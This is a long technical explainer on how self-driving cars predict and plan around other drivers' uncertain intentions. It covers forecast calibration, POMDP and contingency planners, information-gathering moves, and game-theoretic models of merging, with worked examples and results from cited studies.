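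These datasets are also cleaner than a moving car's measurements, because their makers remove sensor errors after recording. When Salehi and colleagues added realistic noise to Argoverse 2, DeMo++'s error grew by a factor of 1.3 at the low noise level and 3.9 at the highest. The worst noise affected vehicles that were out of range of the car's own sensors and reported their positions by radio, so a car that relies only on its own sensors should lose less accuracy.

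### Why drivers are hard to read

Some of the error is unavoidable because, six seconds before changing lanes, a driver may not have decided to do so. Intentions also change in response to others, including the ego vehicle. A driver who was about to yield may speed up again if the ego vehicle hesitates.

Similar motions can have different causes. The trailing car might be slowing slightly because its driver is yielding, or because there is a curve ahead or a slower car in front. Drivers can also respond differently to the same gap. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that some yield and others cut in. Their learned policy therefore receives several generated paths for the vehicle ahead instead of one forecast from a formula.

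An indicator is limited evidence of whether a driver will change lanes. Suppose 2% of drivers are about to change lanes, 80% of them signal, and 1% of the other drivers have left an indicator on. A flashing indicator would then raise the probability of a lane change from 2% to 62%, and one lane change in five would come without a signal. Kılınç and colleagues could not use this evidence, because none of the 28 measurements they took from the highD dataset describes an indicator.

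Learned predictors have particular trouble with rare behaviour. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests them on computer-generated encounters with emergency vehicles, where drivers pull over or stop in unusual places. The simplest method, which assumes that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction, had an error of 5.6 metres over five seconds, while the errors of the seven learned predictors ranged from 7.8 to 14.8 metres. Several of the learned predictors had never trained on this kind of data, but the same is true of a car that encounters an ambulance for the first time.

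### Can the car trust the probabilities?

A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. An accurate predictor can still be poorly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time but always 99.9% confident. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by their stated probability, find the difference between that probability and the actual frequency in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size.

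Kılınç and colleagues measured an average error of 5.6 percentage points in the boosted trees' probabilities and 9.3 in the Gaussian mixture's. They then used held-out data to map each predicted probability to the observed frequency of lane changes, which cut the errors to 2.2 and 3.6 points with almost no effect on accuracy. Some of the original errors were larger than the averages suggest. When the uncorrected trees put the probability of a lane change between 20% and 40%, lane changes happened considerably more often than that. A car that relied on these probabilities and moved alongside a neighbour whenever the predicted risk was below 30% would take a larger risk than it was designed to accept.

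Corrections like this are reliable only in traffic similar to the data they are based on. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that calibration has received little attention in motion prediction. It also reports that current systems tend to be underconfident in familiar scenes and overconfident in new or interactive ones, where overconfidence does the most harm.

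Poor calibration can affect the driving directly. In one scene in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a poorly calibrated predictor did not predict that a vehicle behind might turn right, and the planner produced a jerky path that did not account for the risk. With a better-calibrated predictor, the same planner avoided the area where the vehicle might turn. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested the effect more widely, on recordings of pedestrians. Large improvements in calibration raised the planner's success rate, while small ones had no noticeable effect. The better-calibrated predictors also led to somewhat longer routes and travel times, so part of the added safety came from slower progress.

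### Does lower prediction error mean better driving?

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to two planners in a simulator of dense city traffic. They scored the driving on safety, speed and comfort, and found no significant correlation between these scores and the predictors' average error on recorded data. With one planner, predictors with larger errors even appeared to produce better driving.

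Most of the mismatch arose because the other road users in a recording do not react to the ego vehicle. When Tran and colleagues measured the error during the simulated drives instead, it correlated strongly with driving quality. This change accounted for 70% to 77% of the mismatch, depending on the planner.

Computing time also affected driving scores. When the planner had to decide 30 times a second, it scored 0.75 by assuming other cars would keep a constant speed and 0.62 using HiVT, a neural predictor that took 24 times as long to run. With one decision per second, constant speed scored 0.76 and HiVT 0.75. Faster chips would narrow the gap at 30 decisions per second, but a larger model on the same chip would widen it.

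The same mismatch affects forecasts of the ego vehicle's path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares the plans of an end-to-end system with the path a human driver took. The plans were typically 1.2 metres from the human path in runs that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in completed runs.

Baniodeh and colleagues, however, found that driving in a realistic simulator improved as their models grew and training error fell. They compared models of one design over a wide range of sizes, whereas competitors on a benchmark are often nearly tied. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on a Waymo leaderboard. Large reductions in error can therefore improve driving even if a lead of a few centimetres does not.

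Bouzidi and colleagues tested predictors in 50 interactive scenes from real traffic, in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. One planner used only each vehicle's most probable path. The other prepared for several paths and delayed committing to a plan until it was clearer which path the vehicle would take. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and an at-fault collision reduces it to 0 for that scene. The error in the table is the average distance between a vehicle's actual path and the best of six predicted paths, measured on the predictors' own test data.

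| Predictor | Error (m) | Score, one path | Score, several paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Simple physics | 2.2 to 3.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger prediction error, yet the car drove at least as well with it under both planners. With the planner that used a single predicted path, predictions from simple physics worked as well as either model. Autobot did badly with that planner, probably because the path it rated most likely kept changing, which made the car switch plans. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such instability and driving quality, so the importance of stable predictions may depend on the planner.

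The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of neural predictor. Even with perfect foresight, the planner that prepared for only one path collided in six of the 50 scenes, while the one that prepared for several collided in one. With Wayformer's forecasts, preparing for several paths cut collisions from seven to three but lowered the average speed from 9.4 to 8.2 m/s.

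## How should a car act while it is still unsure of another driver's intention?

Whether a car should merge depends on both the probability that the driver behind will yield and the value of each outcome. Suppose merging scores 10 points if the driver yields and -200 if the driver does not, while giving up the gap scores 0. If $p$ is the probability of yielding, the expected score for merging is $10p - 200(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 200/210, or about 95.2%. Merging therefore loses 11 points on average when the probability is 90% and gains 1.6 when it is 96%.

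The car can also wait and watch. Suppose the gap will stay open for one more observation. In that time, 30% of the drivers who are going to yield will slow down slightly, and so will 10% of those who are not. If the car starts out 90% sure that the driver will yield, it will see the driver slow down in 28% of cases. Its belief then rises to 96.4%, and merging is worth 2.5 points. In all other cases it gives up the gap. Waiting is therefore worth 0.28 × 2.5 = 0.7 points, more than either merging now or giving up.

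The same calculation at 96% gives 2.08 points for waiting, compared with 1.6 for merging at once. So if there is no penalty for waiting, the car should wait even though its belief has passed the threshold. Without a penalty, another observation never lowers the expected score, and it raises the score whenever it might change the decision. A car with no penalty for delay will therefore hesitate far too long by human standards.

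With a 0.6-point penalty for waiting, waiting is still worth 0.1 points when the car estimates a 90% chance that the other driver will yield, so the car waits. At 96%, waiting is worth only 1.48 points, less than merging immediately, so the car merges. If the penalty were above 0.7 points, the car at 90% should give up the gap immediately. These choices assume that the probabilities are well calibrated. If drivers yield in only 90% of the cases that the car rates at 96%, each of those merges loses 11 points on average.

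### Four planners, one merge

Simpler planners leave out part of this calculation. The table shows what four of them would do in the example when waiting is set at 0.6 points and half of all drivers are willing to yield.

| Planner | What it assumes | At 90% | At 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | The driver will do whatever is most likely | Merges | Merges |
| Random drivers | The driver's behaviour is a fresh draw from the whole population at every step | Gives up | Gives up |
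| QMDP | The next observation will reveal the intention | Waits | Waits |
| Full POMDP | The next observation will be as informative as the model predicts | Waits | Merges |

The first planner is overconfident. The second ignores everything it has seen this driver do, so its estimate stays at 50%. QMDP first works out the value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ of each action as if the state were known, then averages over the belief:

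$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a).$$

At 96%, QMDP assumes that the car will learn the driver's intention in the next step and merge safely in 96% of cases. This gives waiting a value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.6 = 9 points, but its true value is 1.48. Lauri and colleagues explain that QMDP takes much less computation than a full solution but is poorly suited to problems where success depends on gathering information.

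A full POMDP planner considers each observation it might make and the belief $b'$ that would follow:

$$Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b').$$

$R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and $V(b')$ is the value of acting as well as possible from the new belief. With one driver, two intentions and one observation, the calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic. The simulated freeway has up to ten other cars with eight hidden parameters each, and the planner plans 40 steps ahead, so computing an exact answer is infeasible.

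### Searching a tree of beliefs

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, introduced an approximate method called POMCPOW, short for "partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening". It represents the belief as particles, each a complete guess at the hidden state, and builds a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

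1. Draw one particle from the current belief.
2. Choose an action for the ego vehicle. The rule picks the highest value of $Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(h)/N(h,a)}$, where $h$ is the sequence of actions and observations so far and $N$ counts visits. The first term favours actions that have scored well, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried.
3. Simulate one step to get a new state, an observation and a reward.
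4. If this action still has few branches for the number of times the search has tried it, open a new branch for the observation. Otherwise pick an existing branch, favouring those that came up most often.
5. Store the new state in that branch, with a weight equal to the probability of the branch's observation given that state.
6. If the branch is new, estimate the remaining score with a quick simulation under a simple default policy. If not, draw one of the branch's stored states according to the weights and return to step 2.
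7. Add up the rewards and update the average score of every action along the path.

In the freeway task, the planner ran 1,000 of these simulations per decision, looking up to 30 seconds ahead. The limit in step 4 was $4.5\,N^{0.1}$ branches, or about nine after 1,000 tries. After the simulations, the car takes the action with the best average, observes what happens, updates its belief and starts again.

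Steps 4 and 5 are needed because speeds and positions are continuous, so two simulations almost never produce the same observation. If every observation got its own branch, the tree would never grow past its first layer. Earlier methods solved that by limiting the number of branches, but each branch still held a single state, so from the second step on the search treated the other drivers as known. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a version of this simpler search converges to the QMDP answer no matter how long it runs. With weighted particles, one branch can hold several types of driver who might all have produced the same observation, so the uncertainty carries over into later steps.

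A test called Light Dark shows how much an agent can gain by gathering information before acting. The agent moves along a line, scoring 100 for declaring that it has reached position 0, losing 100 for declaring it anywhere else, and losing 1 per step. Its position readings are accurate only around position 10, so a good plan is to go there first, even if that means moving away from the goal. The POMCPOW planner averaged 56.1 points, while QMDP, which headed straight for the goal, averaged −6.4.

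In the same paper's lane-change test, by contrast, DESPOT, a planner whose search does not weight its particles, outscored POMCPOW by 36.0 to 30.9. The car could learn enough about the other drivers by driving among them, so it gained more from a better search than from more detailed beliefs about them. POMCPOW also has not been proved to converge to the best policy. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, proved this only for a simplified, related algorithm that uses the same weighting.

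### Three lane changes in 1,000 metres

In their 2020 freeway study, Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared these approaches on the exit task, using the same search algorithm for each so that differences in the results come from how each planner treats uncertainty. The two baselines did not estimate individual drivers' types. One assumed that every driver was "normal". It usually reached the left lane but caused many unsafe events (hard braking or very slow driving). The other treated driver types as random at every step. It could be very safe, but it reached the left lane in at most 80% of runs, however low the penalty for unsafe events.

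Compared with these baselines, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe events or raised the success rate by 50% (a relative increase, such as from 60% to 90%). Its whole Pareto curve lies closer to the corner where driving is both safe and successful, and the penalty $\lambda$ determines how much of the improvement goes to safety and how much to progress.

The gain over planners that also estimated driver types was smaller and depended on how strongly drivers' traits were correlated. When the traits were unrelated, planning with the average of the belief was overconfident, QMDP did much better, and POMCPOW did better still, but all three fell well short of a planner that knew every driver's parameters. When aggressiveness determined all the other traits, all three nearly matched that planner. At a correlation of 0.75, the results were in between.

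In the 2017 study by Sunberg and colleagues, when drivers' traits were unrelated, the best-guess planner gained little, but a planner that considered the whole belief closed about half of the gap to perfect knowledge. That planner used the simpler tree search, which tends towards QMDP. So a car can get much of the benefit by allowing for several kinds of driver, even if it is wrong about how soon it will be able to tell them apart.

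Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested the planners with wrong models of the driver population. Getting the correlation between traits wrong lowered performance only gradually. Underestimating how much drivers vary lowered it more. When the model assumed time gaps between 1 and 2 seconds, and similarly narrow ranges for the other parameters, but the real ranges were twice as wide, results worsened both in absolute terms and relative to perfect knowledge. Overestimating the variation barely lowered performance. A designer who is unsure how much drivers differ should therefore assume a wide range.

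In all these tests, the simulated drivers still followed the IDM and MOBIL, as the planner assumed, and the planner had exact measurements of every position and speed. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the main weakness of the study. Their drivers have fixed types and no changing intentions, so the results show the value of knowing that a driver is aggressive but don't measure the value of knowing that a driver is about to yield.

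### One beginning, several endings

Contingency planning is a more direct way to handle a few distinct intentions. The car computes one plan per intention but requires all of them to begin with the same movements. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the shared part as a trunk and write the problem, in essence, as

$$\min \sum_{i} w_i\, J_i \quad \text{subject to every branch being safe, and } u_k^i = u_k^j \text{ for } k < t_b.$$

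Here $J_i$ is the cost of branch $i$, $w_i$ is its weight (often its probability), and $u_k^i$ is its control at step $k$. The branching time $t_b$ is when the car expects to be able to tell the intentions apart.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s and a van in a side street 45 metres ahead may pull out and block the lane. The car can brake at up to 6 m/s² and will know in one second whether the van is pulling out. If it holds its speed until then, it needs 53 metres to stop, which is more than it has. If it plans for the worst from the start, it brakes at 4.4 m/s² to a standstill, which is usually unnecessary. With a contingency plan, it brakes at 3 m/s² for one second. It can then still stop within 43 metres of where it started, and if the van stays put, the car has lost only 3 m/s.

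In this formulation, a branch's probability affects how much it influences comfort and speed, but even an unlikely branch must be free of collisions. This differs from the merge example, where a high enough probability of yielding justified accepting some risk. A planner can also drop a branch once it is improbable enough. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an example of the probability at which a car might treat another driver's choice as settled, and point out that this is only as reliable as the probability estimate.

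The guarantee covers only the branches in the plan, which may not include a van reversing into the road. The number of branches also grows quickly with the number of drivers. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026), which studies a version where the other drivers also plan strategically, defines a scenario as a combination of one intention from each other driver. Ten other drivers with two possible intentions each therefore give 1,024 scenarios. Specialised solvers can handle some dense scenes in tens of milliseconds, according to Zheng and colleagues, but larger trees need pruning, which may remove the scenario that then occurs.

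Choosing $t_b$ is also difficult. In the van example, a car that expects to know the van driver's intention after one second but learns it after two no longer has room to react. If the planner sets $t_b$ much too late, the car stays cautious longer than necessary. Some recent planners therefore recompute the branching time as they drive. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates the shared segment and the later branches with a learned model of how all the vehicles will move together, but Zheng and colleagues note that it keeps the branching time fixed, gives every scenario the same weight and cannot guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step.

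Contingency planning still involves a trade-off between safety and progress, because the first part of the plan, which all branches share, has to suit the worst branch as well as the likely one. This helps explain why, in tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the planner that prepared for several paths was safer but slower.

### Moves that reveal an intention

Most contingency planners, like QMDP, assume that the other driver's intention will become clear whatever the car does. Zheng and colleagues call a planner passive if it takes a forecast of other drivers' behaviour as given, and active if it models how they will respond to the ego vehicle. An active planner can choose a movement partly to learn what another driver intends. For example, the car might signal and drift slightly towards the lane line to see whether the driver behind makes room.

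In the merge example, suppose that when the ego vehicle makes this move, drivers who are going to yield visibly slow down 90% of the time instead of 30%, while the others still do so 10% of the time. Suppose also that the move carries a penalty of 1 point, slightly more than waiting does. If the driver slows down, the belief that they will yield rises from 90% to 98.8%. The move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 5.1 points, compared with 0.1 for waiting. QMDP would never choose the move, because it is based on the assumption that waiting would reveal the same information, which leaves only the extra penalty to count.

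A probe can also change what it measures. Sunberg and Kochenderfer include a test in which one submarine hunts another. Active sonar finds the target at any range but alerts it, which lowers the chance of a hit to 60%. Using the sonar is still part of the best strategy, and POMCPOW scored 69.2 against 28.0 for QMDP. On the road, the driver behind may take the drift as a threat and close the gap, or may yield only because of it. The ego vehicle has then influenced the driver's intention as well as learned about it, so the calculation above, which assumes the driver had already decided, no longer holds.

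The freeway experiments give no evidence that probing is useful, since the car there never had to give anything up to get information. The case for probing in traffic rests on more interactive situations, such as the intersection that Lauri and colleagues describe, and on a good model of how people react. With a poor model, the car may mistake an unrelated touch of the brakes for a willingness to yield.

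### Policies that learn from inferred intentions

A reinforcement-learning policy doesn't build a search tree before each decision, so its information about other drivers has to come from its inputs or its memory. A designer can give it a belief about each driver's type or intention, or forecasts of their paths. Alternatively, the policy can be a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations. In principle, memory is enough, because the best action in a POMDP depends only on the history of actions and observations, which the belief summarizes. In practice, the network then has to learn to infer other drivers' intentions from the same reward it uses to learn to drive.

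In August 2026, Fang and colleagues tested the effect of forecasts using a system called KDDRL, for "knowledge-data dual-driven reinforcement learning". It drives on a simulated 420-metre stretch of three-lane German highway. One network outputs a lane-change decision every 2 seconds, and a second sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The reward rises with speed up to 180 km/h, and falls by 1 for each lane change and by 100 for a collision.

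Both networks receive two extra inputs. One is a forecast of the distances to the cars ahead, in the ego vehicle's lane and the lanes beside it, 1 and 2 seconds from now. A generative network trained on recorded traffic produces it by refining a first estimate from the IDM. The other input is a lane-change hint, which combines how likely a human driver would be to change lanes with MOBIL's assessment. Removing these inputs had the following effect:

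| Version | Average speed (km/h) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL, no learning | 146.6 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 152.5 | 3.4 |
| With lane-change hint | 157.3 | 2.6 |
| With hint and forecasts (KDDRL) | 159.4 | 0.1 |
| KDDRL, both networks deciding every 0.1 s | 157.7 | 0.9 |

Adding the forecasts cut collisions from 2.6% to 0.1% and raised the speed slightly, so better information appears to have improved both safety and progress. When traffic was 50% denser, the full system, KDDRL, had a collision rate of 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for each of two earlier learning methods. When a car 100 to 300 metres ahead braked to a stop, KDDRL collided in 1.0% of runs and the other two methods in 24.8% and 24.1%. But those methods differ from KDDRL in more than their inputs, so the ablation in the table is better evidence of the forecasts' effect.

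Even the ablation does not show whether inferring intentions made the difference. The simulated drivers follow the IDM and MOBIL models, and Fang and colleagues list a single set of parameters for them, so there were few hidden differences between drivers to infer. The forecasts were off by 4.4 metres on average, a large error for two seconds. Assuming constant speed would give an error of only 4 metres after two seconds, even for a car braking at 2 m/s². Fang and colleagues did not test a version with constant-speed forecasts, which would show whether the policy needed the learned model or only some indication of where the cars ahead were going. They also did not test a version with forecasts but no lane-change hint. The forecasts also leave out the cars behind, whose drivers decide whether a merge is safe.

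The rule-based driver in the first row had no collisions. KDDRL was 9% faster, and its collision rate of 0.1% would be one collision in 1,000 runs, too few to show which of the two is safer. KDDRL was safer than the learned drivers that had less information.

### When better information helps both

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) tests a planner whose model of other drivers is deliberately wrong. A car waits to turn left or right at a T-junction without traffic lights. The planner assumes that every other car keeps either a constant speed or a constant acceleration, estimates which, and searches a tree every 0.25 seconds. The simulated drivers actually follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The paper compares the planner with a fixed rule under which the car goes when the time to collision exceeds 4.5 seconds.

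| Turn and method | Time to cross (s) | Collisions (%) | Braking by others (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, belief planner | 10.65 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Right, fixed rule | 10.73 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Left, belief planner | 10.37 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Left, fixed rule | 10.77 | 0 | 0.19 |

For right turns, the belief planner offered a better trade-off across a range of settings. It saved less than 0.1 seconds in light traffic but up to 6 seconds in denser traffic, where safe gaps are rarer and recognising one matters more. For left turns, it was 0.4 seconds faster but had two collisions in 1,000 runs. Bouton and colleagues suggest that errors in its model may have caused the collisions, since its forecasts were off by 2.15 metres after 2.5 seconds and missed some rapid manoeuvres. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because they chose a threshold for it that caused no collisions in 1,000 runs.

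The reward also contributed to this. Crossing adds 100 and a collision subtracts 2,000, the same ratio as in the merge example, and every quarter-second subtracts about 5. If the alternative to going now is a 10-second wait for a gap that is certain to be safe, the wait subtracts 200, and going now has the higher expected reward whenever its probability of success is above 90.5%. A planner that maximises this reward will use its information about other drivers to save time. It will also make them brake two or three times as long, because the reward has no term for their braking.

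Inferring drivers' intentions or types therefore improves both safety and progress only under fairly specific conditions. Drivers must differ in ways that change what the car should do, and their movements must show the difference before the gap closes. The planner's model of drivers must be roughly right, or at least err towards assuming too much variety. The reward must not lead the policy to use all of the gain to drive faster. Where drivers are nearly alike, a fixed assumption about them works almost as well. In dense traffic where nobody intends to yield, the car won't create a gap even by knowing every driver's intention perfectly.

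## How can a car merge when no gap opens unless someone yields?

Suppose a lane of slow traffic moves at 5 m/s with 8 metres between cars. The ego vehicle is 5 metres long and requires 4 metres of clearance at each end, so it needs a 13-metre gap. If it correctly predicted every driver's path for the next minute, it would find no such gap. Yet a single driver could open one by slowing to 4 m/s for five seconds. People merge in traffic like this every day because another driver slows down for them.

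### The freezing robot problem

Robotics researchers ran into the same difficulty with robots moving among pedestrians. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. Poor forecasting seemed the obvious cause, since the region where each person might be grows with every second of prediction until it covers the whole floor.

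Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that better forecasts do not cure it. The planner looks for the robot path $f^R$ with the lowest expected cost,

$$J(f^R) = \int c(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\; p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z)\; df,$$

where $f^i$ is the path of person $i$, $z$ is everything observed so far, and $c$ adds up the length of the robot's path and the penalties for collisions. With perfect forecasts, $p$ puts all its weight on the true paths, and the robot has to fit its own path around them. Each extra person leaves less free floor, so in a room of fixed size the lowest achievable cost keeps rising. Adding uncertainty makes it higher still, because each person then blocks more of the room.

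The flaw is that $p$ does not depend on $f^R$. The planner forecasts people as if the robot were absent, although people make room for each other all the time. Trautman's remedy is to predict everyone together, robot included:

$$p(f^R, f \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \psi(f^R, f) \prod_{i=R}^{n} p(f^i \mid z^i).$$

The product describes where each person and the robot would probably go if left alone. The factor $\psi$ makes near-collisions improbable. For each pair at each time step, it contributes $1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$, where $d$ is their distance apart, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ its strength. With $\alpha = 0.99$, this is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at $3h$. Futures in which several people each shift a little therefore become more probable than futures in which anyone collides. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes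 the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations. If someone keeps coming straight at the robot, the observations eventually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the joint model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. They collected 488 runs over about three months. At close to one person per square metre, the best version of the joint model did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacts to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

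The robot's first body was a low frame with a camera and a laptop. Diners hardly noticed it in a crowd, so the researchers added a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People can't cooperate with a robot they haven't seen, just as drivers can't cooperate with a car in their blind spot. An operator also walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably influenced the crowd.

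Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) point out two other weaknesses of the 2010 model in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The model assumed that everyone's destination was known, and its interaction term was written by hand. They learned the interaction from recordings of pedestrians instead. The robot in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) does not rely on cooperation. It predicts where a crowd is about to close in and steers away early, which cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenes. That suits a robot with a whole floor to use, but a car at the end of a ramp has one lane to enter and no way around it, so it depends on somebody yielding.

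### A merging game

When two drivers are heading for the same piece of road, each can push or wait. Whether one yields depends on what each expects the other to do. The table gives the ego vehicle's score first and the other driver's second.

| | Other driver pushes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle pushes** | −96, −96 | 3, 1 |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose going first is worth 3 to a driver, letting the other go first is worth 1, a standoff is worth 0, and a collision is worth −96. If the other driver pushes with probability $q$, pushing is worth $3(1-q) - 96q = 3 - 99q$ to the ego vehicle, and waiting is worth $q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.03$, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both drivers to push 3% of the time, since neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is inefficient because both drivers wait in 94% of encounters ($0.97^2$).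 One goes first in just under 6%, and they collide in about one in 1,100. If they replayed the game every two seconds, it would take 34 seconds on average before anyone moved.

A higher penalty for crashing makes a standoff more likely. With a crash penalty of $C$, each driver pushes ahead with probability $3/(C+4)$. At a penalty of 9,996, that probability is 0.03%, and both drivers wait in 99.94% of encounters.

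If other drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, their best response is to push every time, because that scores 3 instead of 0. The self-driving car then scores 1 per encounter, which is more than the 0.03 it averages in the equilibrium above, so yielding is not a mistake in a single encounter. But the car still has to merge after letting one driver past, and the next driver has the same incentive to push, so it waits until the traffic thins out.

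A priority rule that both drivers know removes the standoff. If cars from the two lanes take turns, as in a zip merge, one driver scores 3 and the other 1, for an average of 2. Neither gains by breaking the rule as long as the other follows it. But the rule needs very high compliance, because the driver with priority should go only if the chance that the other pushes anyway is below 3%. Drivers who have never met can share a rule because they learned it from law or custom. Policies trained against copies of themselves can also settle on a rule, but it may not be the one people use.

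### Moving first

The game has two stable outcomes without any randomness: the ego vehicle pushes and the other driver waits, or the reverse. If the ego vehicle visibly moves first, it can choose between them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this idea. It solves one optimisation inside another:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x_0, u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H).$$

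Here $x_0$ is the present state, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the planned actions of the car and the human driver, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their rewards. Solving the inner problem gives the driver's best response to each plan the car considers. Solving the outer problem gives the plan that earns the car the most reward, given that response. This is a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh obtains the driver's reward by applying inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations that people gave in a driving simulator.

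In an example on the poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the leader-follower planner merges ahead because it predicts that the driver will brake. The same optimisation produced cars that blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first, though nobody had programmed these behaviours as signals. In a user study, people responded as intended. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the planner was also more efficient than one that treats people as obstacles, and adds a version that inches forward to find out how a particular driver will react.

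The planner's safety depends on how accurately it predicts the other driver's response. In the merging game, a leader that pushes scores 3 if the driver is paying attention, while a leader that waits lets the driver go first and scores 1. If a share $\varepsilon$ of drivers don't notice the push and keep going, the expected score for pushing is $3 - 99\varepsilon$. This is greater than 1 only if fewer than about 2% of drivers are inattentive. A planner that assumes every driver responds sets $\varepsilon$ to zero without testing that assumption.

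It also assumes that the human accepts the role of follower. A driver who expects the car to yield will also push ahead. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, argue that leader-follower games suit a four-way stop, where the order of arrival determines who leads, but that much of traffic has no set leader.

### How many steps ahead does the other driver think?

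If each driver's choice depends on the other's, the reasoning can go on forever: I yield if you push, you push if you expect me to yield, and so on. Level-k reasoning stops this after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, such as driving at a constant speed, without considering anyone else. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to a level-1 driver, and so on.

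In the merging game, a level-0 driver pushes, and each higher-level driver assumes the other is one level below. A level-1 driver therefore waits, a level-2 driver pushes, and a level-3 driver waits. Two level-1 drivers end up in a standoff and two level-2 drivers crash, although each reasoned correctly from what they assumed. Thinking further ahead than the other driver doesn't help unless the car knows how far ahead the other driver thinks. The car can treat the other driver's level as another hidden trait and keep a belief about it. If it believes that 90% of drivers are at level 1 and 10% at level 2, it expects 10% to push. That is above the 3% limit, so it should wait.

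The level-k model is attractive because it doesn't require drivers to compute an equilibrium, which people probably don't do at the end of a ramp. Its weakness is that its predictions depend on how level 0 is defined. If level-0 drivers stop for everybody instead of driving on, drivers at every higher level switch from pushing in to waiting, or from waiting to pushing in.

### Social value orientation

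All these calculations assume drivers who care only about themselves, yet people let others in at some cost to their own progress. Schwarting and colleagues describe this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. They write it as an angle $\varphi$:

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the driver's own reward and $r_2$ the other driver's. At 0° the driver is egoistic. At 45° both rewards count equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. An angle of −45° describes a competitive driver, who wants to come out ahead of the other. In psychological studies about half of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic.

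Suppose the driver behind loses 2 points by slowing down and the ego vehicle gains 3. The driver yields if $-2\cos\varphi + 3\sin\varphi > 0$, which holds for any angle above 34°, so a prosocial driver makes room and an egoistic one does not. If we divide the formula by $\cos\varphi$, $\tan\varphi$ plays the same role as the politeness factor $p$ in MOBIL, so the "normal" driver with $p = 0.5$ has an angle of about 27°.

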